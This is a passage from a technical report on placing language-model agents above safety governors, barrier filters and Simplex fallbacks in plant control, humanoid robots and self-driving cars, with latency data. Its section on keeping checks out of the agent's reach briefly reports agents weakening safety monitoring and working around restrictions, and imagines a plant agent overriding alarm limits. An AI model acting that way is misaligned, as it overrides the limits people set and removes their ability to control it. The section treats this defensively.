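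*v*<sub>k</sub> = *v*<sub>k−1</sub> + *κ* (*r*<sub>k</sub> − *v*<sub>k−1</sub>), with 0 ≤ *κ* ≤ 1

At each step, the software simulates the plant and its inner loop with the new setpoint held constant. It then chooses the largest *κ* for which the prediction stays within all limits. A *κ* of 1 applies the request unchanged, and a *κ* of 0 keeps the old setpoint.

The earlier heater overshoots each step by 20% and trips at 95 °C. If the governor has to keep it at or below 94 °C and the heater is steady at 70 °C, a request from the agent for 92 °C would trip it. The largest acceptable step is 20 degrees, so *κ* is 20/22, or 0.91, and the governor applies 90 °C. Once the heater has settled there, the governor can add the last 2 degrees, and the temperature peaks at only 92.4 °C.

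*Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that a governor of this kind keeps the constraints at every step if the starting state and setpoint are admissible. The proof works because keeping the old setpoint is always a safe choice. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) also assumes that the inner loop is stable and that the software measures the plant's state accurately.

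These assumptions concern only the plant, its model and its sensors, so if they hold, the limits hold even when the agent answers late, answers at random or misreads an alarm.

### The control barrier function filter

If the agent issues actuator commands, the filter has to correct the command itself. Engineers describe the safe set with a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter then picks the command *u* closest to the requested one that satisfies

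d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* *h*

*h* is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge, so the plant never crosses it. If some permitted command always satisfies this condition, *h* is called a control barrier function.

For a tank that must stay below 90%, *h* can be 90 − *L*, where *L* is the level. If *q* is the inflow and *o* the outflow, both in percentage points a minute, the condition becomes

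*q* ≤ *o* + *α* (90 − *L*)

With an outflow of 2 and *α* = 0.1 per minute, the filter allows an inflow of up to 4 at a level of 70%, 3 at 80% and 2.1 at 89%. It passes any smaller request unchanged.

This *h* assumes the filter can change the inflow instantly. If the valve takes a minute to close, the tank could still exceed 90%, so the engineer has to include the valve's position in the state and find a new *h*. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calls constructing such functions for nonlinear plants with limited actuators an open problem. It also warns that the filter's optimisation may find no solution, or find one too late.

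Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters act. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them because their output changes gradually, whereas switching between controllers can cause chatter. Jäger and colleagues cite chatter as a reason to avoid them, since small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because a filter whose output changes smoothly when measurements are exact may still chatter when the sensor is noisy.

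### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture applies the agent's command until the plant is about to leave the region from which a trusted backup controller can recover it. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers developed it about 20 years earlier for industrial process control. In the version in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the software predicts the plant's state one step ahead. It applies the requested command if that would keep the plant in the safe set, and the backup controller's command otherwise.

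In the car example, the backup is full braking. If the software checks every 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres between checks, so braking has to start when the gap falls below 16.5 metres. One check later, the car would have less than the 15 metres it needs. The agent takes 40 seconds to respond, so it isn't involved in this decision.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take in a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, and performs the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system acted, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

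Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Each safety decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period. They calculated the recoverable regions in advance, so the robot only had to look up whether its predicted position was inside one.

Their software returns control only when the robot is well inside the region, so that control doesn't switch back and forth at the edge. With a slow agent, the software should also discard every answer pending during the takeover and wait for one based on a reading taken after the recovery.

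The backup controller normally needs a safety proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in such designs the software keeps the most recent recovery path that passed its check, and if the backup controller can't produce a new path that passes, the plant follows the stored one to a state where it can safely remain.

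### Handling a message from the agent

Eslami and Yu recommend treating a language model as a source of proposals, which deterministic software accepts, modifies or rejects. For a setpoint, the software can proceed in this order:

1. Stamp each request with the time of the measurement and attach the same stamp to the answer. The software has to do this itself, because the model might write the wrong time.
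2. Discard the answer if it has expired or if a decision based on a newer measurement is already in force.
3. Check the schema, the agreed format of the message. It must contain one number, in the right unit, for a setpoint that the agent may change.
4. Check the number against the range and rate limits.
5. Predict the effect from the latest measurement, and reduce or reject the setpoint if the plant would break a limit.
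6. Move the applied setpoint gradually to its new value.
7. Restart the watchdog, a timer that runs independently of the agent.
8. If the watchdog runs out, hand over to the fallback controller.

The expiry time depends on how fast the plant can change. If a tank's level can move by at most 4 points a minute, and a decision still makes sense after a change of 4 points, answers expire after 60 seconds. The 60 seconds must start when the level is measured, because an answer that took 40 seconds to produce would otherwise be treated as new when it arrives.

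Only an accepted decision should restart the watchdog timer. Many systems also monitor a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running, but an agent's computer can send heartbeats for hours while every answer fails the checks.

### A setpoint that arrives 40 seconds late

Suppose an agent sets the inflow of a tank whose pumps trip at a level of 90%. At 10:00:00 the tank is 70% full, with 2 percentage points a minute flowing in and 2 flowing out. The agent wants to fill the tank before a busy period and decides on an inflow of 4 points a minute. At 10:00:10 the outlet pump stops. The agent's answer arrives at 10:00:40, when the level has risen to 71%.

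The answer is 40 seconds old, so it hasn't expired. It contains one number in the right unit. The permitted range is 0 to 4, and the inflow may change by up to 2 points a minute per decision, so the request passes the fourth check as well.

For the fifth check, the software needs to know how long the setpoint could stay in force. In this plant the watchdog runs out after five minutes and closes the inlet valve, which takes another minute. While the valve closes, the inflow averages half its earlier value. With nothing flowing out, an inflow of *q* therefore takes the level to

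71 + 5*q* + 0.5*q*

The requested inflow of 4 would take the level to 93% and trip the pumps. If the governor has to keep the level at or below 87.5%, the largest acceptable inflow is 3. This is halfway between the old setpoint and the requested one, so *κ* is 0.5.

The software raises the inflow to 3 over the next minute and restarts the watchdog. If every later call fails, the inlet starts closing at 10:05:40 and the level stops rising just below 87.5%.

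The prediction has to start from the latest measurement. If the software had used the agent's reading from 10:00:00, when the outlet pump was still running, it would have predicted a level of 80% and accepted the full request. The actual level would have reached 90% after 4 minutes and 45 seconds, just before the watchdog timer expired.

An inflow of 3 is safe here, but no operator would send more liquid into a tank whose outlet pump has just stopped. The governor doesn't catch this because it only enforces limits. A simple extra rule would have prevented the mistake: when a pump stops, the software cancels all pending answers and calls the agent again with the new readings.

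### When holding the last value is unsafe

Many control systems keep the last setpoint when a new one fails to arrive, but that setpoint can become unsafe when conditions change. In the example, an inflow of 2 is safe as long as the outlet pump is running. After the pump stops, the same inflow raises the level from 71% to 90% in nine and a half minutes.

The same problem affects the classical reference governor, whose proof relies on the old setpoint remaining safe. Oveissi and Goel studied governors that update their model of the plant from measurements as they run. After an update, the old setpoint may no longer pass the check, and the classical rule allows only values between the old setpoint and the requested one. If the tank in the example had been 80% full, only inflows up to about 1.4 would have been acceptable, but the rule would have allowed only values from 2 to 4.

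The modified governor searches the whole permitted range of setpoints. If none satisfies all the limits, it chooses the one with the smallest predicted violation. This worked in three simulations, the largest with 100 state variables, but the paper doesn't prove that it always will.

An engineer can still choose to hold the last value if the plant settles safely at that value under every foreseeable disturbance. Otherwise the last value should expire too, and the software should then move the plant to a state where it can stay without further decisions. For the tank with a stopped outlet pump, that means closing the inlet.

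### What the checks miss

A setpoint can satisfy every limit and still be wrong. An agent that leaves the heater at 90 °C overnight violates no limit, but it wastes energy and may ruin the product. The software could compare each setpoint with the one a simple conventional rule would give, and flag large differences for an operator. The operator has to review each flagged case, because the agent may have used information that the rule leaves out.

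The prediction depends on the model's accuracy. The governor limited the heater's step to 20 degrees because its model had an overshoot of 20%. If the heater has aged and now overshoots by 30%, the same step peaks at 96 °C and trips the heater. Engineers can plan for the worst plausible overshoot, but this gives the agent less freedom.

A faulty sensor undermines all the checks that use it. If the tank's level gauge sticks at 71%, every prediction starts from 71%, and the governor keeps approving an inflow of 3 points a minute while the tank fills up. The expiry check doesn't help because the readings still carry fresh timestamps. Comparing sensors can catch this fault. If the flow meters show that inflow and no outflow, the level has to rise. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation sensor could make the F-16's system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so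 the system monitors its own inputs and stays inactive when one has failed.

The fallback can also be dangerous. Closing the inlet is right when the outlet pump has stopped, but if the pump is still running, it empties a tank that is 70% full in 35 minutes and then runs dry. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The engineer therefore has to list the states in which each fallback is safe and provide another for the rest.

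Stricter checks aren't always safer, because people stop using systems that interfere too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably cause pilots to switch off the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Its designers studied when pilots would start a recovery themselves and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

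### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to edit the limits, alarms or watchdogs that constrain it. Every guarantee in this section depends on them staying fixed. If the agent can raise the tank's limit from 87.5% to 95%, the governor will enforce the wrong limit even when it is working correctly.

An instruction in the prompt isn't enough to prevent this. The agent's account should be able to write only to a queue of proposed setpoints. The checks should run under a different account, and preferably on a different computer, because an agent that can run commands may be able to stop any program on its own machine. The watchdog and the protection system should keep working if the agent's computer fails. An agent that adjusts an optimiser's limits, as in the third row of the opening table, can do so only within outer limits that it can't change.

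An agent can undermine safeguards without malice. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. An agent told to prevent unnecessary shutdowns in a plant could similarly treat a low alarm limit as an obstacle to its task.

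People still need a way to change the limits and turn the checks off. F-16 pilots can disable the collision-avoidance system, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option increased their trust in it. Plant operators should have the same control, with a record of every change. The agent may recommend a new limit and explain why, but a person has to enter it.

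## How robots divide planning from motor control

A standing humanoid robot that begins to lean has less than a second to correct itself, but a model planning how to clear a kitchen may think for several seconds. Humanoid makers therefore run several neural networks at different speeds on the same robot. They use written planning at the top level of control, but some also use networks derived from language models much closer to the motors than Du and Chan's range of seconds to minutes would suggest.

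### Figure's three layers

In 2025, the robot company Figure introduced Helix, a pair of networks that controlled a humanoid's upper body. Helix 02, from 2026, controls the whole body and adds a third network for balance. The table combines details from Figure's *Helix* and *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Layer | Size | Speed | What it receives | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2: goals and language | 7 billion parameters in Helix | 7–9 times a second in Helix, unpublished for Helix 02 | Camera images, the robot's state, an instruction in words | A latent vector |
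| System 1: movement | 80 million in Helix | 200 times a second | The newest latent vector, cameras, touch sensors, joint positions | Target positions for all joints |
| System 0: balance | 10 million | 1,000 times a second | The joint targets, the state of the joints and the motion of the body | Actuator commands |

A latent vector is a list of numbers that gets its meaning as the networks are trained together. When someone tells the robot to walk to the dishwasher and open it, System 2 combines the instruction with what the cameras show and writes a vector to shared memory. System 1 uses the vector in memory without waiting for a new one. At the original Helix's speeds, System 1 sent between 22 and 29 sets of commands for each vector. It also has its own camera input, so it can follow a moving object while the vector stays the same.

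System 1 therefore always works with a slightly outdated goal. Figure prepared it for this by training it on System 2 inputs from an earlier moment, offset to match the delay on the real robot.

System 0 learned to balance in simulation by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The robot in the earlier example took 0.70 seconds to go from a lean of 1 degree to a lean of 10 degrees, and System 0 could send 700 commands in that time.

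The lower two layers run at rates that differ by a factor of 5, and the upper two differed by a factor of about 25 in the original Helix. Both ratios exceed Skogestad's minimum of 4, but his rule compares how quickly control loops settle, and Figure has published only how often each network runs.

The main evidence for Helix 02 is a video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. Figure published no success or failure rates for either system, so the video could show a typical run or the best of many. Figure says that System 0 keeps every motion safe and stable, but gives no test results or proof.

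### What runs beneath Google's and NVIDIA's models

Google DeepMind released its latest robot models on 30 July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns each step into motor control. The reasoning model calls the VLA as a tool. A smaller VLA can run on the robot itself. Parada doesn't give control rates or say whether the lowest layer is learned or classical.

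NVIDIA's GR00T models have a similar division. NVIDIA describes the first, GR00T N1, as combining a vision-language model that interprets the scene with a second network that generates movements. NVIDIA added its reasoning model Cosmos Reason in version N1.6. *ATLAS* (2026) cites version N1.7.

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, connected GR00T N1.5 to a lower-level learned network, also called SONIC, that controls a humanoid's whole body. GR00T sends SONIC a motion token, a code of 64 numbers that specifies a movement, and sets the angles of the hand joints directly. SONIC combines the token with recent joint readings and outputs a target position for each joint. A PD controller, which is a PID controller without the integral term, then drives each joint to its target. The lowest layer is a classical controller, whereas in Helix 02 a learned network sends the actuator commands.

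The robot averaged a 75% success rate across five tasks, with 10 to 20 trials per task or object. It put an apple on a plate in 90% of trials. It succeeded in only 60% of trials on the hardest task, which was to carry a can to a bin, step on the pedal to open the lid and throw the can in.

Luo and colleagues also tried having GR00T send explicit body poses instead of motion tokens. On the three tasks they compared, average success fell from 68% to 27%, and the robot never completed the can task. But motion tokens are harder to check for safety. Software can check a pose against limits on reach or posture, whereas a token has no units and no obvious permitted range. The same applies to Helix's latent vector. An engineer who uses motion tokens or a latent vector has to check the joint targets instead.

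The classical controllers at the lowest level don't make this robot safe either. A PD controller keeps a knee close to its target angle even if SONIC chooses angles that tip the robot over. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation and say the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic movements.

### Action chunks

A large VLA usually can't calculate a new command every 20 or 30 milliseconds, so it predicts a sequence of future commands, called an action chunk, all at once. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with π<sub>0.5</sub>, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, a chunk had 50 commands. The robot executed 30 commands a second, so one chunk could last about 1.7 seconds.

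Roboticists call it synchronous execution when the robot stops and waits for the model, and asynchronous execution when the robot keeps moving while the model works. In asynchronous execution, a new chunk of commands is already out of date when it arrives. If the model takes 80 milliseconds and the robot executes a command every 20, the first four commands in the new chunk are for moments that have passed. The simplest software discards those four and switches to the fifth.

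Switching from one action chunk to the next can go wrong. Suppose an arm is reaching past a cup, and the old chunk goes round the left side while the new one goes round the right. Either path is sensible on its own, but if the robot changes from one to the other halfway, it may hit the cup. The model also chose the new chunk from an old camera image, and once the robot starts executing that chunk, it can't take anything new into account until the next one arrives.

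*React When You Need To* (2026) addresses this last problem with event-triggered calling, in which the robot calls the model when the scene changes. If the robot instead calls the model after a fixed number of commands, the number the engineer chooses affects reaction time more than the model's speed does. On a fast GPU, Lu and colleagues' asynchronous robot executed 46 commands from each chunk when it picked up drinks, but only 5 when it played table tennis. By the earlier reaction-time formula, its slowest reaction with the same model would be more than 1.5 seconds when picking up drinks and about 0.3 seconds when playing table tennis.

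Smoother transitions can also make the robot less responsive. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA with 4.7 billion parameters that takes 80 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. The model receives the commands the robot has already committed to, so that each new chunk follows smoothly from the last. Successive movements tend to be similar, so a model trained this way may learn to continue the old movement and rely less on the camera images. Xiaomi's researchers therefore let only the first few new commands draw on the old ones directly.

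### How much delay a chunked policy can take

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four ways to handle the delay. Earlier studies had mostly tested delays of up to four control steps, which is 80 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. Agouzoul's table of deployment options, which uses estimates for the VLA π<sub>0</sub> from Jiang and colleagues' hardware model, shows why that range is too narrow.

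| Where the model runs | Estimated latency | Delay in whole steps of 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Data-centre GPU over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Fast cloud server, wired connection | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| Data-centre GPU over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor, a computer on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Data-centre GPU over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
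| Slow cloud server over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

Real systems can be much slower than this. Lu and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds for π<sub>0.5</sub>, a later version of the model, on an RTX 4090. Agouzoul measured 405 milliseconds per chunk for SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 600 million parameters, on the older RTX 3090. At 50 commands a second, that is a delay of 20 steps, the longest in the study.

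The four methods work as follows.

- **IT-RTC** keeps the commands that the robot will have carried out by the time the new chunk arrives and steers the model towards a chunk that continues from them. It needs no retraining, but SmolVLA took 16% longer per chunk.
- **TT-RTC** pursues the same goal through training. The model practises with simulated delays and learns to continue from commands that it can no longer change, so it takes no longer to run.
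- **VLASH** works out where the robot will be when the chunk arrives, by adding up the movements already under way. The model then plans from that position, although its camera image is still old.
- **A2C2** leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that looks at the newest image at every step and corrects the next command.

Agouzoul tested them on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has a robot arm carrying out 40 household-style tasks, and each method made 400 attempts at each delay, with SmolVLA as the underlying model. These are the approximate success rates:

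| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| IT-RTC | 75% | 20% |
| TT-RTC, trained on delays up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| TT-RTC, trained on delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 8 or 16 steps | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Without correction, a policy that succeeded in most attempts failed in about nine out of ten when it used old images. The 400 attempts are enough to rule out chance. The differences between the methods are harder to interpret because IT-RTC beat the uncorrected policy by 14 points even with no delay, so some of its advantage must come from something other than handling delay.

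The VLASH result is an upper limit because Agouzoul gave the model the true future positions from the recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would have to predict. In LIBERO, nine numbers describe the arm's position but each command has only seven, so the software couldn't predict the position by adding up the commands. Agouzoul followed the method's original developers in using the true positions instead. Giving VLASH the same advantage on the other benchmark made little difference, but Agouzoul doesn't consider this conclusive because the two benchmarks differ so much.

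The other benchmark, Kinetix, has fast two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the policy controls forces. This policy has only about 310,000 parameters and isn't a VLA. With chunks of 16 commands and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 solved more than 90% of the puzzles, while the uncorrected policy solved fewer than 40%. TT-RTC held up much better than it did on LIBERO, and the range of delays used in training hardly affected it. VLASH was more sensitive to that range. With chunks of 30 commands, training it for delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 improved its results at long delays but lowered them by nearly 10 points at short ones.

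A2C2 did best at most delays on both benchmarks, and its design is a small version of layered control. A slow model generates a movement, and a second model that needs only 7 milliseconds per step corrects it using fresh measurements. The tests ran in simulation with a constant delay. On a robot, the delay varies with the network connection and the load on the GPU, and the study doesn't measure how the methods perform under varying delays.

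### Sending the first movement early

Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the delay before the robot can move. Models such as π<sub>0.5</sub> generate a chunk of 50 commands by starting from random numbers and refining all the commands together, usually in ten passes. The robot can't move until the last pass is finished. The first few commands depend closely on where the robot is now, so the model can settle them with less refinement than the later ones. FASTER finishes the first command in one pass and sends it to the robot while the model continues to refine the rest.

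The model has to process the camera images before its first pass, so cutting the number of passes from ten to one speeds up the robot's reaction by less than a factor of ten. The researchers measured the time to the first command with two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two consumer GPUs.

| Model and GPU | Standard method | FASTER | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, RTX 4090 | 80.0 ms | 62.1 ms | 1.3 times |
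| π<sub>0.5</sub>, RTX 4060 | 303.3 ms | 238.6 ms | 1.3 times |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 113.7 ms | 44.8 ms | 2.5 times |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 399.5 ms | 129.2 ms | 3.1 times |

In the next experiment, a robot arm controlled by π<sub>0.5</sub> tried to return table-tennis balls. The model had trained on about 14 minutes of demonstrations, and each setting had 15 trials. A miss scored 0, a weak return 0.5 and a strong one 1, so the averages below aren't success rates.

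| Method | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0 | 0 |
| Asynchronous, no correction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TT-RTC | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| FASTER | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The robot that paused between chunks never hit the ball. TT-RTC is no faster than the uncorrected asynchronous method, yet it scored higher on both GPUs, so the smoothness of the swing matters as well as its timing. FASTER had the highest averages, but with so few trials, its confidence intervals overlap with those of TT-RTC. FASTER's early commands can also be less accurate. In a simulated benchmark of five consecutive tasks, X-VLA completed an average of 4.15 with its normal method and 4.09 with FASTER.

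### Taking the language model out of the motor path

In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting the fast part of a VLA run without waiting for the slow part. DASH, from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division, has a vision-language model that interprets the scene and a separate action network with its own camera input. As in Helix, the action network uses the latest interpretation even if a new one isn't ready.

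On an RTX 4090, the vision-language model took 53 milliseconds per pass with 0.8 billion parameters and 193 milliseconds with 8 billion. The action network and image preparation together took 50 milliseconds with either model. When these steps ran in sequence, the system produced 9.7 new chunks a second with the smaller model and 4.1 with the larger one. DASH produced 20 a second with either model.

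The benefit to the robot's performance is less certain. Wang and colleagues made 250 attempts per setting in a simulator that keeps running while the model computes.

| Size of the vision-language model | Success, in sequence | Success, DASH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 62.7% | 65.9% |

DASH did better at every size, but the largest difference was 5.9 points. If both systems had a true success rate of 65%, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one comparison in six. Splitting the model without retraining it gave no improvement. The action network first had to be trained with outdated interpretations, as Helix's System 1 was.

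Giving the action network its own camera input had a much clearer effect, raising the success rate from 55.0% to 69.5% with the 4-billion-parameter model. A fast layer that gets all its information from a slow one acts on old information, no matter how often it runs.

On a real humanoid, DASH completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the sequential system. The two systems also used different methods to line up overlapping chunks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to that difference. The objects stood still, so the trials don't show how much the faster updates would help with moving ones.

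### Networks derived from language models are already fast

These robots are a serious objection to the idea that language models belong only in slow layers. π<sub>0.5</sub> and X-VLA both start from models trained on images and text, and they return table-tennis balls or move an arm within a fraction of a second. The on-device VLA from Google DeepMind (2026) is derived from the company's Gemma language models and outputs robot actions directly as numbers.

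An advertised command rate can be higher than the rate at which the language-derived model runs. Helix's 200 commands a second come from System 1, a much smaller network than the 7-billion-parameter language-derived model above it, which runs 7 to 9 times a second. π<sub>0.5</sub> supplies 30 commands a second, but most of them come from a chunk the model had already generated, and it needs 80 milliseconds to take in a new image on an RTX 4090. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), interpreting the scene takes about 319 milliseconds per pass, while calculating the movement takes about 4.6.

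Even so, several new outputs a second is much faster than seconds to minutes, which supports the view that Du and Chan's limit applies to models that write before they act.

Each fast network in these robots is a trained reflex that takes in images and numbers and does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce a movement or a latent vector, without generating text. A language model that generates 100 tokens a second would produce half a token in the 5 milliseconds between two of System 1's commands, and about 12 tokens between two of System 2's vectors.

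Because the amount of arithmetic is fixed, a reflex's delay also varies much less. Agouzoul timed SmolVLA on the same input 100 times and found a 95th percentile of 407.5 milliseconds, less than 1% above the mean, so an engineer can plan for a delay of about 405 milliseconds. In Lin and Wang's measurements, GPT-6 Astra's 95th percentile was 56% above its median, although it was answering many different prompts on a shared server.

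Whether a network handles planning or motor control should depend on what it has to do before it produces an output. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs movements in one fixed calculation can run several times a second if tests show that the robot tolerates the delay.

### What the robot gives up for the speed

An engineer can calculate the delay margin of a PD loop from its gains and a model of the motor. No comparable calculation exists for the learned networks above it in SONIC, or for Helix 02's balance network, so the evidence must come from trials. SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements on a real robot, which is a good result but is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Helix 02's balance network sends 240,000 commands in a four-minute task, but the video of one successful run is weak evidence of how the network would respond to a push or a wet floor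 that its simulations didn't cover.

A safety filter beneath the network can restore part of the guarantee by enforcing limits on joint angles, speed or force. Balance is harder to protect, because a humanoid that stops moving mid-stride falls over. A fallback controller would have to bring the robot to a stable stance from any position in which it might take over. Neither Figure nor Luo and colleagues describe a controller proven to do this.

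If the planner sends a latent vector instead of text, people and software also can't read the plan before the robot acts. Software can compare a written instruction such as "carry the knife to the sink" with a list of forbidden objects. With a latent vector, a mistake may not be visible until the robot moves. In a design with a written plan at the top and a reflex below, people or software can still check which task the robot will do, but not the movements it will use to do it.

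### How far the gap narrowed in 2026

Much recent work has aimed to make motor control faster or better informed. *RAVEL* (2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) on moving objects, in a simulator that doesn't pause for the model, and found that lower latency substantially improved performance. Feeding in recent camera images helped further. *EagleVLA* (2026) is designed for the weaker computers on board a robot and varies how often the large model runs, based on its confidence in its prediction of what will happen next.

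*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that processes a continuous video feed and reasons in text about the next step while a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries out the current one. The robot no longer has to stop and wait for each decision. The reasoning takes as long as before, but it happens during a movement that the VLA can manage alone.

The model judges timing only roughly. Asked to sort video frames into five stages of task progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. When asked to find the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. At 50 millilitres a second, that is 48 millilitres of coffee, not counting the time the model takes to answer. The model could decide that a cup needs filling, but a level sensor or a fast visual policy should stop the pouring.

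Hansen and Xu also report that the model halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. They call sub-second latency necessary for operating robots safely, but give no response time for this stop. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The model may still detect a person whom a simple sensor would miss, so its stop is worth having as an additional safeguard. But the stop that the robot depends on has to come from a separate sensor and controller with a known response time.

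## What reasoning models decide in self-driving cars

A robot arm can often stay still while it waits for its model's output, but a car on a motorway can't. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 60 metres to stop at the 7.5 m/s² braking assumed earlier, plus the distance it covers before the brakes come on. Other driving decisions, such as which exit to take, can wait much longer. Developers have therefore tried language models at several levels of the car's control system.

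### How long each driving decision can wait

The times below are rough figures for ordinary traffic. The figure for trajectory planning comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025), which gives 100 milliseconds as the typical real-time requirement for self-driving.

| Decision | Time available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising and emergency braking | Hundredths to tenths of a second | Correcting a skid |
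| Trajectory planning | About 0.1 s per update | The exact path and speed for the next few seconds |
| Lane changes and yielding | One to several seconds | Whether to take a gap in the next lane |
| Unusual scenes | Several seconds, or more if the car slows down | A police officer directing traffic by hand |
| Routing | Seconds to minutes | Turning back from a closed road |

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second and its model starts each call as soon as the previous one ends. As calculated earlier, the model can then take up to twice its response time to react to an obstacle. The last column adds the 60 metres the car needs to brake.

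| Response time | Distance during one call | Longest distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 66 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 120 m |
| 5 s | 150 m | 360 m |

A model that always answers within 0.1 seconds can plan trajectories and make all the slower decisions. It could also trigger the brakes, but a simple controller connected to the radar would do so sooner and more predictably.

With a response time of one second, the model can still choose lanes. If a car in the next lane is 40 metres behind and closing at 10 metres a second, the gap closes in four seconds, and the model reacts within two. But it can't be responsible for braking, because it would have no margin in the earlier example of the slower car ahead.

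A model that reasons for five seconds is too slow to pick a gap in the next lane, because the gap will have closed by the time it answers. It can still choose a route, and it can deal with an unusual scene if the car detects it from far enough away or slows down first. At 5 metres a second, the car travels only 25 metres during those five seconds and can stop in less than two metres. So a fast planner can give a slow model time to work out what is going on by slowing the car whenever a scene looks strange.

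### From a slow adviser to a model that writes while it drives

Two designs from 2024, DriveVLM-Dual and AsyncDriver, paired a slow language model with a fast planner. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveVLM as combining scene analysis with hierarchical planning. DriveVLM-Dual added a conventional driving system because the model was slow and judged positions poorly. In AsyncDriver, the language model passed internal features to a real-time planner, which kept running between the model's updates.

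Du and Chan report that work on autonomous driving consistently puts the language model above a low-level controller. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are an exception because the network that plans the trajectory also generates the reasoning.

An Alpamayo model takes in recent camera images and the car's motion. It writes a short text linking a driving decision to its cause, such as "the car is stopping because a pedestrian is crossing." NVIDIA calls this text a chain of causation. A second network uses the model's internal record of the images and text to generate a trajectory, by the same kind of repeated refinement as π<sub>0.5</sub>. The trajectory specifies the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Conventional controllers then steer the car along it.

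Alpamayo is therefore a deliberative agent, yet Cao and colleagues measured a response time of only 99 milliseconds. Writing 40 tokens of text took 70 of those milliseconds, and without the text the model needed 29. The second network produces the trajectory because writing it as tokens too would have raised the response time to 312 milliseconds.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues timed the released version on different hardware and got a very different result (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is a 2-billion-parameter model for in-car computers. Its figure comes from the summary of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

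| Model | Hardware | Response time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 without reasoning text | RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation GPU | 29 ms | 0.9 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with 40 tokens of reasoning | The same | 99 ms | 3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | DRIVE AGX Thor, a car computer | 160–190 ms | 4.8–5.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1, released code | DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | About 4 s | 120 m |

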